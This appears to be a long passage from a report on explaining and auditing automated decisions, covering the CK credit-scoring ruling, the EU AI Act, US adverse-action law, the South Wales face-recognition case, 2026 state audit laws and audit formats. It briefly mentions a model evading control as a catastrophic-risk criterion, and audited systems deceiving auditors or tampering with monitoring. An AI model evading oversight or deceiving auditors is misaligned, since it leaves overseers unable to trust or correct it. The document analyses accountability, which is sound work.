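The judges wanted verification because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone operator had refused her a contract of 10 euros a month. They reasoned that the right to an explanation would be useless if a company could supply false information and nobody could tell. In 2022 they asked the Court of Justice what counts as meaningful information, and what should happen when it includes a trade secret.

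### The procedure and principles actually applied

The wording of the GDPR did not settle the first question. Where the English version has "meaningful", other language versions use words closer to "useful", "relevant" or "important". The Court treated these meanings as complementary and relied mainly on the purpose of the right, which is to give people the information they need to contest a decision. They cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for it.

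The Court therefore held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand and obtain. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The company must find a simple way to convey its criteria, however complex the system is, but it does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

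The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian judges could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if it told her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. But the Court left the decision to the national judges and did not say that one such statement would always be enough.

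CK was entitled to see any profile the company had made of her for the phone operator. The company also had to explain how it had reached the rating in that profile and why it contradicted the one it had sent her.

A company therefore does not have to disclose a model's internals to meet this right. Disclosing them would not be enough either, because CK could have received the formula and still lacked an explanation. Not needing the internals helps an auditor with only black-box access, since she can still produce counterfactuals.

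However, the case concerned a secret system, and Dun & Bradstreet presumably knew its own formula. The Court did not have to decide what a company must do when nobody, including the developer, can say which principles a model applies. The Court did say that complexity is no excuse, which suggests that such a company must find another way to explain its decisions or stop making them automatically. The expert group's guidelines would let auditability replace an explanation nobody can give, but the ruling leaves little room for that in decisions covered by Article 22.

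The words "actually applied" could also be a problem for an external auditor. As with the two banks whose models gave matching scores, she could not tell whether CK's address mattered in itself or as a sign of CK's ethnicity. Given the Court's suggestion, it is probably enough for most scores to state that a different address would have changed the result. But if the model did infer ethnicity, that statement would be true but would leave out the principle CK had most reason to contest.

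### What an authority can check in confidence

Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that believes an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. That decision should not leave the person with no information.

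The expert listed the formula, the values and the other people's scores as an explanation for CK. They would make a poor one, but in this procedure a reviewer needs them to check whether an explanation is true.

Suppose a company tells a woman that it rates her age, job and address from 0 to 100 and that all three count equally. She has 90 for age, 60 for her job and 75 for her address, so her score should be the average, 75. In fact the address counts for 60 per cent of the score and the other two for 20 per cent each. Her score is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.6 × 75, which is also 75. She has no way of detecting the false statement from her own result. A reviewer can detect it by looking at a second case in which only the address differs:

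| Value for address | Score if all three count equally | Score if the address counts for 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 45 | 65 | 57 |

The reviewer could run the second case on the system or look for a real person with those values in the company's records. Those records contain other people's personal data, so the company cannot simply send them to the woman. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and their staff are bound by professional secrecy. An authority that lacks the technical skill could bring in an outside auditor, much as the Vienna court brought in its expert.

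Confidential review supports the explanation but does not replace it. The Court ordered companies to submit disputed information so that someone could decide how much of it the person should receive. If a competent authority examined the formula and told CK only that it had found no fault, that assurance would have some value, but she would still have no reasons that she could contest.

### Whether an auditor could write the explanation

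In the refused-loan example, the auditor found that the woman would have got the loan with a debt of 10,000 euros or an income of 38,000. A bank could put this finding in a letter to her almost unchanged. It is short, it is true of the model, and it concerns the decision about her. Going by the Court's suggestion, a judge might accept the letter if it also made clear which of her personal data the model had used.

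To get that far, the auditor would need to test the version of the model that was running on the day of the refusal, which is possible only if the bank has kept it. She would also need to know every input to the decision. A loan applicant fills in a form, so most of the inputs are visible, but a credit assessment company may use records that the applicant has never seen. An auditor who could change only the details on the phone operator's order form might have missed whatever Dun & Bradstreet held about CK. She would need outside-the-box access to those records, even if she never saw the formula.

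The auditor would also have to choose which changes to report, and the purpose of the legal right should affect that choice. Lenders who want to give helpful advice tend to mention things an applicant can change, such as debt. The expert's list included date of birth and sex. An applicant can't act on "You would have been accepted if you were a man", but she would have excellent grounds for contesting the refusal. An auditor who reported only what the applicant could change would leave out some of the most important reasons.

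The duty to explain stays with the company. An auditor can draft the letter, but the company has to send it and defend it. Few companies would pay an auditor to examine every refusal, so it would be more practical for the company to generate the letters automatically and for the auditor to test a sample. Suppose she takes 200 letters, each naming a change that the company claims would have reversed the refusal. She makes each change and resubmits the application. If the model still refuses 30 of them, 15 per cent of the letters in the sample are false. With a margin of error of about 5 points, between 10 and 20 per cent of all the letters are probably false.

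That result would be far more relevant to the right to an explanation than an accuracy figure or a comparison of approval rates, because it concerns the explanations people receive. But each applicant still depends on her own letter, and if it is false and was not in the sample, she will not learn that from the audit.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank may fall outside it if a loan officer considers the model's score but makes the actual decision. The AI Act reaches further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, including credit. According to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement in a decision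 does not remove a system's high-risk status under the Commission's draft guidelines.

Three articles of the Act deal with understanding such systems. The Act uses "provider" for the company that this reference calls the developer.

| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developer | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with clear instructions for use |
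| 14 | Developer | The people who oversee the system for the deployer | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions must state who made the system, what it is for, how accurate it is, and what is likely to make it less accurate or cause harm. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups. An external auditor can test most of this by comparing the system's results with the developer's claims.

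The item that matters most to a refused applicant is the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, which the developer must describe only "where applicable". If the system has no such ability, the bank might receive complete instructions and still have no explanation to give her. The developer would still have to meet the general requirement that deployers can interpret the output, but it is uncertain how much explanation that requires. The bank could hire an auditor to produce the missing explanation by querying the model.

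The European Commission's text of *Article 14* also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. An auditor could confirm that the manual contained a warning by reading it, but she would have to watch loan officers use the system to find out whether the warning worked.

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except those listed under critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national laws may create further exceptions. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so someone in CK's position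 would normally rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 does not require an account of how the model works. A bank could tell the refused woman that an officer had considered the model's score, and that the main elements of the decision were her debt and her income. BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, they may well expect an explanation similar to the one the Court of Justice required for CK. They could also accept much less, because "main elements" is a looser phrase than "procedure and principles actually applied".

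An auditor could help with the first part of the explanation, the system's role. Banks may describe a score as advice, and their records can show whether that is accurate. If officers followed the model in 990 of 1,000 recommended refusals, an applicant who read that a person had made the decision would be misled. To check this, the auditor needs the bank's logs and, ideally, interviews with the officers, but not access to the model's internals.

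### When the right under Article 86 takes effect

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act shortly before most of it began to apply, postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III with one small exception. Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2, will apply to the systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

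Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment did not change or postpone it. It has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

Nobody can use Article 86 in practice yet, because the EU has postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. While the amendment was still a proposal, the Commission explained in slides for national officials that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 may apply but has no practical effect (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). The final amendment kept this structure, so an applicant whom a bank refuses with the help of a model can expect to use Article 86 from 2 December 2027 at the earliest.

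Even then, many people may be unable to use the right to an explanation. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private banks have no such deadline. The law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that once a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling units of the same type without new obligations if the design stays the same. A bank could then buy an old credit model in 2029 and owe its applicants no explanation under Article 86.

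Much may depend on what counts as a significant change. Banks often retrain credit models on newer data. If retraining alone does not count, a model could give quite different answers from the version on sale in 2027 and still be exempt. An auditor could measure how far the decisions had shifted by running the same applications through both versions, but a court would have to decide whether a change in behaviour amounts to a change in design.

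The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates, and the AI Omnibus did not amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to its rules on automated decisions. Any change to Article 22 could affect how far the ruling in CK's case reaches.

### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires notices in some other situations, including certain decisions about jobs and insurance. The duty to give reasons for a credit refusal applies whether a person or a program made the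 decision, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a loan officer sign off on a program's score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied the duty to complex models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lenders were not excused even if their models were so opaque that the lenders themselves could not accurately identify the reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders who use AI could not tick reasons on its sample form if those were not the real reasons.

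The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the head of the CFPB, Russell Vought, as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the CFPB should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports that the CFPB issued a new circular on the same subject, Circular 2026-03, in May 2026. Its number and content are so close to those of Circular 2022-03 that the report may be mistaken.

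The withdrawal removed the regulator's interpretation but did not change the law. Hudson Cook's *Sharpen Your Edge Highlights from the Data Edge*, another law firm's note, describes the notice requirements as "fully intact" and says that lenders still have to give meaningful reasons. A lender could now argue in court that the law requires less of lenders that use opaque models than the CFPB had said. That argument seems unlikely to succeed, because an inaccurate reason is not a reason for the refusal.

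The CFPB amended Regulation B, the main regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in April 2026. The new rule covers three subjects, and Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* does not list adverse-action notices among them. But one change matters a great deal to auditors. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that since 21 July 2026 the regulation has stated that the Act does not make lenders liable for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. The CFPB had already stopped using disproportionate harm as a test for discrimination and was looking for direct evidence of intent.

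A comparison of approval rates, the simplest check an outside auditor can do, therefore has much less legal force under this Act than before, though other laws may still make gaps in those rates unlawful. Individuals have the same right to reasons as before, so the accuracy of those reasons matters more, especially when a model uses data that can stand in for race or sex. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as such proxies.

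The reasons American lenders give for refusing credit are harder to audit than European counterfactuals. A reason such as "Your debts are too high for your income" doesn't include how much lower the debts would have to be, so an auditor cannot make that change and see whether the application is approved. She has to show that debt lowered the score more than other factors did, and the result can depend on which group of applicants she uses for comparison. She can still catch the worst errors, because if the score stays the same however much she reduces the debt, the stated reason is probably false.

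Colorado requires a different kind of disclosure. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there must tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. A customer who finds someone else's unpaid bill in her file can have it removed. A customer whose file is correct will know which data the model used, but she will have to rely on the reasons in the bank's notice to learn which item led to the refusal.

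## Whether an auditor can answer for a system

A company that owes someone an explanation still owes it after an auditor has drafted the text. Explicability also requires accountability, which a bank might hope to pass to its auditor. When a refused loan applicant complains, the bank could reply that an independent firm has examined the model and found it sound, and that she should take any further questions to that firm.

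### Actors, forums and auditors

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister who must defend a decision before parliament, and may have to resign over it, is accountable in this sense.

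In the loan case the actor is the bank, which bought the model, chose the cut-off score and refused the woman. Its forum could be a court or a financial regulator. The woman can also question the bank, but she cannot penalise it, so she usually needs one of these bodies to take up her case. Merely publishing a description of its model would not make the bank accountable, because nobody could question it about the description or act on a bad answer.

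The auditor gives the forum information that it could not easily get for itself. She is not the actor, because she did not decide to use the model and so cannot justify that decision. In most cases she is not the forum either, because she cannot fine the bank or overturn a refusal. Public audit offices are a partial exception. Bovens counts them among the bodies that can act as a forum, but many cannot impose penalties and rely on a parliament to act on their reports. A private firm hired by the bank has even less authority.

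Diakopoulos (2026) similarly argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits do not guarantee accountability, because a forum still has to understand and use the information. An audit can help establish who was responsible for a failure, show lawmakers what to prevent, or prompt a citizens' group to take up an issue. He suggests that auditors investigating responsibility borrow methods from journalism and ethnography to find out who knew what, and when. He also points out that the company under scrutiny will attack any weakness in the auditor's methods, so a careless audit gives it a way to avoid answering. Even a careful study may change little, as when many hospitals were slow to act on the Michigan findings about the sepsis model.

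### The case against delegation

Companies delegate work all the time, so someone has to say why they cannot delegate this. The usual argument has four steps:

1. To answer for a system, a party must justify the decisions behind it, such as buying it, choosing its threshold and keeping it in use after complaints.
2. Only those who made these decisions, or who have authority over them, can justify or change them.
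3. An auditor has no such authority.
4. A company that hires an auditor therefore still has to answer for its system.

A bank could try to get around the third step by giving the auditor authority, for example by promising never to use a model without her approval. But she would then be helping to run the system, and at the next audit she would be checking her own decisions. An auditor can therefore take on responsibility for a system only by giving up some of her independence. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a firm that sells AI assurance, describes a similar problem in which people have reason to doubt an evaluator's objectivity if it helped design the safety controls it is reviewing.

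The bank can fairly be held accountable for a model it cannot inspect, because it signed the contract that forbids it to look inside. It could have insisted on a right to test the model, or bought a different one. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also places the duty to explain on the deployer, which here is the bank. The software company still has to answer for how it built the model and what it promised.

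The bank must therefore justify its decisions itself, but it can still pay an auditor to find out whether the model is biased, and a bank without statisticians probably should. An English court had to consider both points when a police force used software it could not inspect.

### Face recognition in South Wales

In 2017 South Wales Police began using live face recognition in public places. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software from the Japanese company NEC compared each face with a watchlist. When the software reported a likely match, an officer compared the two images before deciding whether to approach the person. If there was no match, the system deleted the person's data almost immediately. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, once on a shopping street and once at a protest, and he took the force to court.

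The Court of Appeal decided *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* in August 2020. One of Bridges's complaints concerned the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. An expert witness explained that face recognition software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, depending on the faces in its training data. NEC, which made the software the police used, would not release details of that data because it considered them commercially sensitive.

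The judges accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not allow the police to discharge their own "non-delegable" duty. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. The police had broken the law by failing to check, although the court did not find that the software was biased.

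The force relied partly on the officer who checked each match, but the judges noted that people also make mistakes when they identify faces. The force also had figures from a police witness, who had reviewed the false matches and seen no sign of bias. However, nobody could calculate error rates from these figures without data on the people the software had not flagged. Suppose cameras scan 50,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, and the software wrongly flags 50 white people and 5 Black people. Ten times as many white people are wrongly flagged, but the error rates are 0.1 per cent for white people and 0.5 per cent for Black people, so a Black passer-by is five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

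An auditor could have measured the error rates without NEC's training data by testing the software on volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory later ran such a test for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police and published its results in 2023. It found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups when the match threshold was 0.6 or above. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others.

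If the force had commissioned such a test before using the cameras, it would probably have met the court's main objection under the Equality Act, but it would still have had to act on the results. The police choose the threshold, so a force that set it too low would have to answer for the extra false matches, even if it had a favourable report on a higher threshold.

An audit of the software would not have resolved Bridges's other successful complaints. The court found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom they put on a watchlist and where they used the cameras. It also found fault with the force's assessment of the risks to privacy and other rights. An auditor might have pointed out these failings, but only the police could correct them.

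The ruling supports the argument against delegation, but it is narrower than that argument. The equality duty applies to public authorities and concerns what they consider before they act. A private bank does not normally owe it, so an applicant seeking a similar ruling against a bank would have to find another duty that the bank could not delegate.

### The American audit laws of 2026

In 2026 three American states passed laws about independent audits of AI. Only Illinois made audits compulsory.

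Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. From 1 January 2028, the act requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements on catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Each developer must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. Developers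 set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so one with an undemanding plan might earn a good report simply by following it.

The auditor may see all the materials she reasonably needs, although the developer can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. She must report whether the developer substantially complied, and explain any material deviation and the reason for it. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how it appoints the senior staff responsible for those controls and what power it gives them. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, but an auditor in Illinois could not accept such a restriction. The report must list the people who carried out the audit, but the Act does not expressly require it to name the senior staff.

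Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, but only on permitted grounds such as trade secrets and security, and must normally justify each redaction. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The Act gives injured people no right to sue, but preserves their rights under other laws and does not relieve developers of any other duty.

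This is a workable form of accountability by Bovens's definition. The developer has to explain its conduct, the auditor supplies information about that conduct, and the attorney general can ask a court to impose consequences. But nobody has to explain how a model works. If the woman's bank used a language model from one of these developers, the audit would cover the developer's precautions against disasters but not her loan.

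California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first does not require anyone to undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". The law directs a state agency to draw up criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each recognised organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence, but it does not have to include its findings about any company's system.

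The second law sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the audited company a report, with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The digest mentions no duty to publish the report or show it to the people whom the system affects.

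Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 originally proposed a state licence for verification organisations (VPAP, *HB797*, 2026). The version that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), requires a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme would be feasible and what effect it would have. The commission must review existing safety standards for developers and deployers, ways of testing whether precautions work, and practice in other states, and it must estimate the cost. Its report is due by 1 November 2026, according to the law firm Williams Mullen (2026).

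| Law | What the auditor examines | Who sees the result | What someone must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with rules on catastrophic risk | The developer; the state and the public see a redacted version | Deviations from the rules and the reasons for them |
| California SB 813 | Controls needed to comply with state law, if there is an audit | The law does not specify | The verification organisation's methods |
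| California AB 1405 | The law regulates auditors and orders no audit | The audited company | That the audit followed the law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | The legislature receives the study | Whether and how the state could set up a scheme |

The refused applicant would not get a reason from any of the four. The Illinois Act comes closest, but it calls for an explanation of what the company did rather than why the applicant was refused.

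### Who answers for the audit

An auditor can answer for her own work but not for the system. Financial auditing has long divided responsibility this way, with managers responsible for a company's accounts and the auditor for her opinion of them. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the new laws, notes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron's executives were still held responsible, and several went to prison.

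An auditor can answer for her opinion only if she is free to form it. The Illinois Act and SB 813 both let a company pay its auditor as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The Illinois Act also forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. These rules stop a company from buying a particular finding, but the company still chooses its auditor and can choose a more agreeable one the next year. An auditor who wants to keep the contract therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks her to be.

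California weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors working for the companies they audit before the bill became law. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters, the final law forbids her to seek or accept a job with the company only while she is taking part in the audit, so she could wait until the audit is over to seek one. A more general rule also forbids her to take on an audit if she has a relationship likely to impair her independence.

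Few people are qualified to do this work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for auditors early, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Mixed teams are one solution, and Desai mentions a new service that combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. But the first Illinois audits may begin before California has registered any auditors.

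It is also unclear what happens to an auditor who does the job badly. The Illinois Act penalises a developer that fails to arrange an audit, but sets no penalty for an incompetent auditor. In California, the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. A developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract, but it would have little reason to complain about an overly favourable report.

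The people harmed by a careless audit might have no claim. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on its accounts when buying shares. If a court took the same view of AI audits, the refused applicant could not sue the auditor. Even if the bank referred her to the auditor, the auditor would have no legal obligation to answer her.

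### The charge of false assurance

Some critics worry that audits can make things worse by falsely reassuring people. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is New York City's Local Law 144, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

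Desai describes how this can happen even when every statement in a report is true. An evaluator agrees to examine a few safeguards, finds them in order and writes a favourable report, which customers take as approval of the whole system. She is particularly concerned about an accord between the White House and large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026. It calls for independent assessments but does not define independence, say who is qualified to conduct them, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does have the gap she describes.

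Defenders of auditing usually answer that auditors should state their limits. Diakopoulos expects a strong audit to state which questions it asked, which thresholds it used and what was wrong with its data. This should help a regulator or a company's board, who have the time and knowledge to read the report. It would do less for a loan applicant who saw only a line on the bank's website saying that an independent firm had audited the model. To help her, the bank would have to state in the same place what the firm had tested.

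Another reply is that without auditors the public would have only the company's word. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but adds that tests often fail to measure what assessors want to know. This reply is a good reason to prefer an outside audit to an internal one, but a weaker reason to prefer a poor outside audit to none, because a regulator who believes someone competent has checked a system may not examine it.

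The Transparency Coalition relies on reputation, arguing that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor. Reputation works fairly well in finance because false accounts are hard to keep up indefinitely. When Enron ran out of money, everyone could see that its accounts had been wrong. A credit model that unfairly refuses some applicants can go on doing so for years without any such collapse. The applicants do not know how the bank treats other people, and the bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor who missed the problem might never be found out.

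False assurance matters most when it affects a person's legal rights. Under an early draft of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified AI system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. With a closed system, the developer and the organisation that certified it would have held most of the evidence that person needed.

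The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can still show the court a favourable report, and the injured person can argue that the auditor never tested for the fault that harmed her.

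## Which audit outputs meet the requirement

A court that receives a favourable audit report has to look at what the auditor produced, which could be a one-line certificate, a table of error rates or an account of a single refusal. None of the common outputs meets all five conditions alone, but some meet conditions that others don't.

### Eight outputs compared

The last column lists the reader who can make the most use of each output. The verdicts on whether an output reaches someone and lets them act apply to that reader. All the verdicts assume the auditor did competent work.

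| Output | Answers how or why | True of the system in use | Reaches the reader | Lets the reader act | Names who is responsible | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass certificate | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Professional choosing a product |
| Group-level metric | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Regulator |
| Accuracy by subgroup, with limits of use | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Professional using the system |
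| Counterfactual for one person | Yes | Yes | If the deployer sends it | Yes | No | Affected person |
| Stand-in model or factor ranking | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Regulator with technical staff |
| Diagnosis of what causes a pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Regulator |
| Record of design decisions and responsible people | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulator |
| Cryptographic attestation | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Regulator or auditor |

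Only the counterfactual gives the refused applicant a reason for her own refusal. If she learns that the model would have approved her if her debt had been 10,000 euros, she can check the bank's figures, dispute them or pay her debt down to that amount. But she still does not know who chose a model that weighs debt so heavily.

Loan officers and doctors get more from accuracy figures for different groups and a description of the model's limits of use. A doctor who knows that a skin-cancer model does badly on dark skin knows when to doubt it, though not why it fails there. A certificate helps her less. It may help a hospital choose between two products, but it covers only the version the auditor tested. It also identifies the company but not who decided to use the model. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions,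 or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. A certificate that comes without its evidence is fragile because no other auditor can repeat the work.

A regulator can use most of the other outputs. A gap in approval rates shows where to investigate. A stand-in model helps technical staff look for odd behaviour, but it only approximates the real model. A factor ranking is also usable, but it may change when the bank retrains the model. A diagnosis of the cause is more useful than either. For example, researchers showed that a health score disadvantaged Black patients because it predicted cost instead of need. A diagnosis identifies the decision that caused the problem, and a record of design decisions shows who made it. With both, a regulator would have nearly everything that explicability requires for the system as a whole, but the applicant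 would still not know why the bank refused her.

### What existing formats contain

Two Singaporean government bodies launched AI Verify in 2022. It combines a checklist with software for testing a model, and a company can apply it to its own system or have an outsider do so. AI Verify Foundation's 71-page *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what a reader of a real report would get, using the example of an imaginary lender whose model predicts which applicants will default.

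The sample covers 11 principles and 85 checks of the company's processes. Most checks require documentary evidence, such as a policy or a record. The only explainability check is whether a company that chose a less explainable model recorded its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. The sample also includes a chart that uses SHAP to rank the eight inputs with the most influence across all predictions. A separate check, under transparency, records that the company does not tell people which factors led to a decision.

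The eight inputs include age, gender and race. Elsewhere in the sample, the two fairness measures the lender selected differ between men and women by at most 4 percentage points. An applicant who read both pages would learn that the model uses her gender and that its error rates are similar for men and women, but not whether her gender affected her own score. She might not even see the chart, because the sample includes advice to consider grouping factors into "more generic categories" if publishing them would expose confidential information. "Race", for example, might then appear as "personal details".

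AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the scheme sets no ethical standards and has "no pass or fail". That makes a report more informative than a certificate, since readers see each answer, but they also have to judge whether the answers are good enough. The May 2025 version of the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 15 checks on transparency and 14 on accountability, up from 8 each in the sample, but still has one on explainability.

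AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes the software's tests as black-box, yet they require the model file. A bank that has only a connection to its supplier's closed model would therefore need the supplier's cooperation to run them. For an external audit, it would also need a competent independent tester. Singapore announced an accreditation programme for such testers in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

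In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a format for describing the audit rather than the system. Auditors using it must justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They must also report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. An auditor of the credit model would have to record which version she tested and what would make her results obsolete, such as retraining.

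Evaluation reports seldom contain the information readers need to judge the evaluation. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems, some written by the developers themselves, and scored each item from 0 (absent) to 2 (thorough). The average was 0.86. Items on access and resources averaged 0.35, and items on how auditors were selected and paid averaged 0.15. None of the reports included the conditions that would make it obsolete. Because the scores measure how fully the reports describe the evaluations, a low score means that readers have little basis for judging the evaluation, which may still have been sound.

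The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 state how much confidence an audit deserves. They have in mind developers of the most capable models, and their cost estimates are very rough:

- **Limited assurance** takes weeks or a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor relies mainly on queries and the company's statements. She might conclude that she found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.
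- **Moderate assurance** takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor sees internal documents, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's tests. She also checks that the model she examined is the one in use, but she could miss long-running concealment.
- **High assurance** takes years and costs several million dollars a year. The auditor has white-box access and can examine any part of the company. She could still miss very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself.
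- **Very high assurance** is continuous and also costs millions a year. Several independent teams inspect hardware and facilities without warning. They should detect even determined cheating, unless it uses a method nobody has thought of.

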